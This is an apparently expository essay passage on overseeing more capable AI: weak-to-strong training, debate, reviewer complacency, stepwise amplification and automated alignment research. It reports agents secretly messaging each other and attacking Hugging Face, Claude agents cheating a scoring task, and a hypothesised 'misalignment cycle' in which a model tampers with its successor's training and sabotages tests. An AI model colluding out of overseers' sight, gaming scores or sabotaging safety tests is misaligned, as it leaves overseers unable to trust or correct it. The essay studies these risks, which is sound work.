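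Rewarding the strong model during training for being confident in its own answers, even when its supervisor disagreed, greatly improved results on the language tests. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest model, the share recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method works when the strong model already tends towards the right answer and the weak model's supervision pulls it away. It would be dangerous for a model whose own tendencies were the problem, because it trains the model to overrule its supervisor's corrections.

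When the gap was large, the strong model also often improved early in training and then got worse as it learned its supervisor's mistakes. On the preference task, stopping at the best point would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that point required the correct answers. A real overseer would not have those answers and might train a model past its best without noticing.

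These experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, which are now several generations old, and the setup may have made the problem too easy. The strong models had been trained on a lot of human writing about the tasks, so the weak labels only had to bring out knowledge the models already had. Superhuman knowledge may be harder to bring out, because no human has written it down. Human mistakes may also be easier for a future model to imitate than a small model's mistakes were for GPT-4.

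Results from a later method are also mixed. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a student model with 7 billion weights improved more with a supervisor of the same size than with one of 1.5 billion. Larger students also seemed to gain more, but the 7-billion student had a 3-billion supervisor and the 3-billion student had a 1.5-billion one, so the larger gain may have come from the better supervisor.

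### Debates in front of a weaker judge

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues also measured how much debate helps a judge who knows less than the debaters. They had language models debate questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88%, and weaker AI judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%.

Much of that benefit may have come from debaters quoting the story. Zachary Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, tested judges who could see everything the debaters saw, and debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

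*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps to explain the difference. In its experiments, one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, another copy of that model criticised or endorsed it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no clear difference in the other two.

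A wider gap in ability didn't make the critic less useful. In one pairing where it helped, the debaters could solve 62.5% of the puzzles alone and the judge only 12.5%. In a pairing where it didn't help, the figures were 65% and 52%. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. In the two unsuccessful pairings, judges checked far less once a critic had spoken. Five pairings are too few for a rule, but the result suggests that whether an overseer checks claims can matter as much as her ability.

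Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on unfamiliar subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). About half the judges began with a mistaken belief. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the share choosing the right answer rose from 41% to 58%. Hearing from a single AI expert, which might be arguing for either side, didn't help.

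That is a real improvement, but 58% is not far above a coin toss. In the reward-model formula, it would put the better answer only about 0.31 ahead. When several people judged together and the researchers weighted their votes, the share rose from 46% to 65%. A share of 65% would double that lead. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could have been chance.

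The best oversight procedure may depend on the size of the gap. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which two models work through their disagreement together. The weakest judges did 6.3 points better on average with this method than with debate, but stronger judges did about 3 points better with debate. If overseers keep using one procedure as the gap grows, their results may decline faster than necessary.

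General ability also doesn't reliably predict who will supervise well. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) had five AI supervisors watch other models do office work for an imaginary online shop. Each supervisor could replace one action, such as a mistaken refund, before it took effect. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, did about as well as the top scorer. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing failures afterwards but prevented the fewest while they were happening. The supervised models were small and made honest mistakes, so the experiment can't show which supervisor would best catch a strong model trying to hide something.

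### Long runs of decisions

A fairly small drop in reliability can make a flawless long run of decisions very unlikely. An overseer who is right 99.9% of the time has a 61% chance of making 500 independent decisions without a mistake. At 99%, as in the earlier example, her chance is 0.7%. Her supervision would seem to collapse if we looked only at whether the whole run was perfect, even though her error rate has risen only from one in a thousand to one in a hundred.

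This matters most when a single mistake is irreversible. Engels and colleagues imagine repeated rounds of oversight, each with a chance p of losing control of an AI permanently. The time until the chance of still being in control falls to a half is

ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p) × the time between rounds

With weekly rounds and p at 1%, that is 69 weeks. With p at 0.1%, it is about 13 years.

Most mistakes are less final than that, and overseers can arrange their work so that more mistakes are recoverable. They can also add a second check. If it catches 90% of the errors that the first check misses, reliability rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the chance of a perfect run rises from 0.7% to 61%. The second check helps much less if it tends to miss the same errors as the first.

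Errors are often not independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes having more chances to go wrong from cases in which an agent keeps using a mistaken result or one error leads to several others. The paper also cites a survey of 86 AI systems in use, of which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. With 99% reliability at each step, ten steps have a 90% chance of going perfectly, so keeping runs short is a sensible precaution, but it removes much of the benefit of an agent meant to work unattended for a week.

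### Overseers who don't know what they are missing

People could adjust to a steady decline if they noticed it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. The researchers asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error but still passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed just 28 of the 71 hidden errors with recorded results.

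Beginners fixed 17% of the errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The increase looks steady, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The task mattered more than the programmer's skill, with success rates ranging from 8% to 75% across tasks.

Participants' confidence gave almost no indication of whether they had caught the error. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They fixed 28% of the hidden errors in the first half and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had turned out, but their average confidence hardly changed.

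A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed half the hidden errors in tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but only one in 11 when a task with correct code came in between. That figure comes from six people, so the true drop may be much smaller. If the drop is real, a more reliable agent could be harder to oversee, because its overseers would rarely see a failure that reminded them to look closely.

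*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) also found that people reviewing an agent's work missed small errors with serious effects. The researchers designed a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. A better display could therefore make an overseer less likely to notice that her oversight is getting worse.

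The gap can also widen because the overseer gets worse. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who hand work to agents lose practice in the skills they need to check it. They build on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that automation leaves operators with little to do except take over in emergencies, which they are then out of practice at handling. The paper argues from earlier research and reports no new measurements, but its claim will seem plausible to anyone who has had to use a map after years of relying on satellite navigation.

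Supervision also suffers when agents work faster than people can review, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls "oversight saturation." Reviewers tire of approving requests and begin approving them automatically, perhaps long before any particular failure gets through, though records would still show that a person had approved every action.

It is hard to say how common this is. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most of the research is either general argument or controlled studies with artificial tasks. Companies could test their own reviewers by planting known errors in real work and counting how many the reviewers catch, as Dissanayake and colleagues did in the laboratory.

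Outside the laboratory, a failure can go unrecognised for weeks, as happened at OpenAI in 2026. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that some of the company's agents began leaving messages for one another in May, on an internal system meant for something else. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI then deleted the messages and repaired the weakness it had found. Agents went on to attack Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July.

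Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. Willison reports that OpenAI found out when, after an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some of its login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them.

The agents had been misusing OpenAI's systems for about two months, though to an outsider oversight might seem to have collapsed in a single week in July. A large gap in ability doesn't seem to explain the delay either. OpenAI's technical report says that the company had switched off certain safeguards to measure what the models could do, and that the guardrails it uses for its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe.

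## Can a very large gap be crossed in small steps?

In stepwise oversight, each trusted system judges one slightly more capable than itself, so no overseer faces a gap as large as the one between a chimpanzee and a human. But each step has to be small enough for the overseer to manage, and a single mistake could put an untrustworthy system in charge of all the later ones.

### A person with a team of copies

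*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a version called iterated amplification, in which a person takes part in every step. One of its examples is choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. An official can't work through everything that matters, so she splits the question into smaller ones, such as what each design would cost and which passengers it would serve badly. She gives each question to a copy of an AI model and weighs the answers to reach a conclusion. Developers then train the model to reach that conclusion by itself. The model improves a little, so new copies of it can help her with slightly harder questions.

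The overseer here is the whole team, which should always be "modestly smarter" than the single model it is training. The team doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the model can still learn from them.

All this assumes that people can split hard questions into easier ones, which the experiments couldn't test. Christiano and colleagues used five puzzles, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points, and replaced the person with a program that already knew how to divide each puzzle. The models learned almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers. They consulted the program at most 24,000 times per puzzle, whereas ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. A group of people could plausibly split that many questions, though the researchers expect realistic tasks to need many more.

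### Aschenbrenner's handover

In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner gives AI a larger role. He doesn't believe people could cross the whole gap by themselves. They would first align the earliest somewhat superhuman systems, that is, get them to behave reliably as intended. He thinks people at this stage, the high schoolers in his comparison, have a reasonable chance of doing so. If people were confident that they could trust these systems, they would put millions of copies to work on alignment research to find out how to align the next, more capable systems.

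The transit official decides how to combine the answers she gets, but under Aschenbrenner's plan, people may eventually have to adopt a safety method they can't understand on the recommendation of a system they trust. He acknowledges that if people weren't sure the first systems were aligned, they can't be sure those systems are honest about their research. He therefore wants very strong evidence before each roughly tenfold advance, and other defences in case the evidence is wrong, such as computers with no internet connection and weaker, trusted models that monitor the stronger ones.

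### When every step has to work

Engels and colleagues work out how likely such a chain is to hold. A trusted overseer plays an oversight game against a somewhat more capable system. If the overseer wins, that system becomes the trusted overseer in the next game. One loss ruins the whole chain, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p comes from the Elo curve that they use for a single game. Smaller steps raise every p, but there are more of them to multiply. Whether this helps depends on who would win if the two sides were equally able. Let A be the overseer's advantage in that case and D the whole gap, both in Elo points. If general ability improves both sides' skill at the same rate, point for point, n equal steps all succeed with a probability of

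1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))^n

| Steps across a 400-point gap | No advantage at equal ability | Overseer has a 400-point advantage at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 56% |

With no advantage, the overseer is 200 points behind at each of two steps and has a 24% chance of winning each game. She has to win both, so she would do better to attempt the whole gap at once. With a 400-point advantage, she is 200 points ahead at each step and has a 76% chance of winning each game. A third step makes each game easier, but not by enough to make up for having to win another one.

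Small steps help only when checking is easier than evading. The overseer's advantage matters more across a wider gap. If the gap is 1,600 points and her advantage is 400, eight steps raise her chance of success from 0.1% to 11%. If her advantage is 800, they raise it from 1% to 78%. A developer planning a long chain of steps should therefore put a lot of effort into finding checks that are hard for an equally able system to beat.

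Engels and colleagues then estimated the chance of success across a 400-point gap in each of their four games, using the best number of steps for each. The estimates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Debate's much higher figure is hardly better than guessing, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The estimates also extrapolate the lines fitted to each game and assume that neither side's skill levels off, so they are more useful for illustrating the method than for predicting what would happen.

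Extra steps don't always help, even in these games. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, where greater ability helps the overseer more than the overseen, the best number of steps rises with the gap. In Backdoor Code, where it helps the overseen more, two steps are best across a medium gap, but across a larger one extra steps are no better than a single step.

### An overseer who can't take the first step

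In an appendix, Engels and colleagues cover the case of an overseer who, like the chimpanzee, falls below a game's minimum competence. Skill is flat below that minimum in their model, so however far short the overseer falls, it has the same chance against any given system as one who can only just take part.

This simplifies the mathematics but hides what is wrong with a chimpanzee as an overseer, because a lucky win counts as successful oversight. A chimpanzee that pointed at one of two debaters at random would win half its games. Each win would count as a check on the next system, even though nobody had learned anything about that system. Cotra's heir likewise learns nothing from a trial that saints and schemers are equally likely to pass.

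Small steps can cross a very large gap only if each overseer is competent to check what its successor does. They wouldn't help a chimpanzee oversee a bookkeeper, because it can't read even a slow bookkeeper's ledger. People are competent to check a great deal of what AI does now, but later overseers might not be competent at everything they have to check. A model that is excellent at finding bugs might be no better than chance at judging whether a new line of research makes sense, and making its successor only slightly more capable wouldn't fix that.

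### Chains of real models

Burns and colleagues tried small steps on chess puzzles by putting two intermediate models between a weak model and a strong one, with each model labelling examples for the next. This recovered more of the gap than having the weak model supervise the strong one directly, especially for the largest models. In early tests on language tasks, the steps helped only a little, and they didn't help at all when the models had to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer. That makes sense, because chess was the only one of the three where a wider gap had made supervision worse. If supervision is poor even across a small gap, dividing a large gap into small ones won't improve it.

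A later experiment in *Trust Functions* (2026) suggests that it matters a lot which labels each model passes on to the next. The models ranged from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, and the task was to play strategy games. The largest model scored 38.1 when the smallest taught it directly and 39.1 when it was taught through a chain. When the researchers kept only the labels that seemed trustworthy, it scored 44.1 with direct teaching and 48.2 with the chain. Filtering the labels raised the score more than adding steps did, and adding steps helped more once the labels were filtered.

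An intermediate model may also make deception harder. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) reports consistently lower deception scores with an intermediate model between a weak supervisor and a strong student. It attributes this to the intermediate model having some knowledge that the weak supervisor lacked, which left the student less room to deceive. But in experiments like these, the researchers know the right answers and can check whether the chain has worked.

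### Mistakes that travel up the chain

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a chain where nobody knows the correct answers. In the plan they examine, each generation of AI agents helps people estimate the chance that the next generation is scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is reassuring, developers release the new agents, which then help assess their own successors.

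Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could go badly wrong even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming. Developers can't safely test an AI by giving it the chance to cause a disaster, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and somebody has to judge how much that evidence proves. When people judge this kind of research badly, training rewards the agents for work that looks right, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Some will be mistakes no person would make. For example, an agent might put "scheming" in the name of a test file and so reveal the test to the model it is testing.

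Small errors can also add up without anyone making a serious one. In iterated amplification, an answer relies on several simpler answers, and Christiano and colleagues found a slight loss of accuracy at each level. If each question is split in two, then after five levels the final answer depends on 32 simple ones. If each of those is right 99% of the time, the chance that all 32 are right is 72%. But errors don't always pass from teacher to student. Burns and colleagues found that larger student models copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did.

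Errors with a common cause are harder to allow for. Suppose ten research papers all conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how AI agents behave, that chance could be as high as 20%. Agents with the same weights and training are likely to share assumptions, and reviewers may share them too.

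Dependence between steps can also raise the chance that the whole chain succeeds. Engels and colleagues multiply their probabilities as if each step were independent, so ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time have only a 35% chance of all succeeding. If the steps always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 90%. But in the other 10% of cases every overseer would fail, so no later overseer would correct the first one's mistake.

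Scientists in other fields can recover from bad judgment because experiments eventually expose it. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and their mistake did no serious harm. But developers who mistakenly believe an AI is safe could release it before they find the error. Developers can learn from the failures of current models, which are often easy to catch, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that methods tested on those models will necessarily work on much more capable ones.

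They do suggest ways to find out more. One team could use AI to hide errors in research papers while another team, also with AI help, tried to find them. Researchers could also give agents the notes from a finished project whose results the agents had never seen, and check how well they completed it. To make reviewing easier, agents could condense a large body of research into a few new experiments for people to examine closely. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith points out that people can evaluate how research was produced as well as the research itself. If they can't follow a proof of safety, they may still know something about how reliable its author has been.

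### Systems that side with one another

In 2018 Christiano and colleagues thought a team of copies would be easier to manage than a team of people, because developers would train the copies only to solve the problem in front of them, so there would be no office politics. But copies that work well together are dangerous if they share an aim that people don't want. The OpenAI agents that left messages for one another in 2026 were not focused only on their own tasks.

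Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, describe how this could corrupt a whole chain. A misaligned AI that helps to build its successor could tamper with the training so that the successor shares its aims, then sabotage the tests that might reveal it. The more capable successor could then do the same. They call this a "misalignment cycle". They don't claim that anyone has observed a complete cycle, but they report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish models in use from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. The people at the bottom of the chain might therefore start it with a misaligned model.

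Defenders of stepwise oversight reply that the human facing the deceiver would have AI help. In a forum discussion of OpenAI's plans, *Introducing Superalignment*, one of them says that what matters is whether a smart agent could slip something like malicious code past a motivated person with an equally smart AI helping her. If her AI is really on her side, this contest is much fairer than a chimpanzee against a human. An AI from a rival developer might be more likely to expose the deceiver, just as ambitious nobles kept watch on a boy king's regent.

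Frequent checks would also limit how far a model could drift. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a form of amplification in which a person with access to the model inspects it whenever it changes. A model that had just acquired a bad aim would then be inspected by a person with help from the version before the change. This fails if the earlier version already had the same aim and was hiding it.

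### No time for small steps

If AI goes from roughly human level to vastly superhuman within a year, as Aschenbrenner fears, dividing the gap into eight steps would leave about six and a half weeks for each. That would have to cover training a system, testing it, investigating anything odd and deciding whether to trust it. By the end, AI researchers might have replaced the designs that the early safety methods were made for. For example, an overseer that relied on reading a system's reasoning would fail if the system no longer reasoned in English.

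Companies also face pressure to take people out of the process. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that sessions with its Claude models spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. As the rest of the work gets faster, those waits take up a larger share of the total time. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, though people at the leading companies still set the overall direction and decide what to release.

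People already see very little of what the agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts in a thousand, people read at most about one in a million. Stepwise oversight is meant to let trusted systems do most of the checking, so this isn't necessarily a failure. But it makes the company heavily dependent on its monitors, because staff will almost certainly never see anything the monitors miss.

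Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* gives the main argument for going ahead anyway, which is that safety research must also be automated to keep pace with AI that helps build itself. Aschenbrenner similarly wants companies to be willing to devote a large share of their computing power to alignment research during any such period. More computing power would speed up the experiments, but people would still need time to decide whether to believe the results.

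### AI systems as alignment researchers

Two trials in 2026 tested whether AI can do some of this research. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* tested AI on the problem of how a weak model can best supervise a stronger one, which every step of a chain requires. Two human researchers spent seven days on it and recovered 23% of the gap between the models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, or 800 hours between them, and recovered 97% at a cost of about $18,000.

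The models they worked with were small, with about half a billion and 4 billion weights. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the improvement vanished when the company tried the method in production. The Claude agents also cheated the scoring in ways the researchers hadn't anticipated. So even on a problem with a clear numerical score, people had to check whether a better score meant better supervision.

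In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) described agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 that tried to train faults such as deception and flattery out of other models, one fault at a time. Their best methods beat the ideas of 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to come up with one proposal, so the comparison doesn't show what they could have achieved by running experiments and trying again. Benchmarks chosen in advance determined whether a method had worked, and the team says it picked this kind of problem partly because it doesn't depend on fallible human judgment.

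These results make Aschenbrenner's handover more plausible for research that a computer can score. In its technical report on the earlier trial, Anthropic says the main difficulty is now designing tests whose quirks agents can't exploit to do well. It also suggests that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let agents move on to problems that nobody can score. But people would first have to recognise that the solution was general, and a high score on the existing tests wouldn't be enough to show that.
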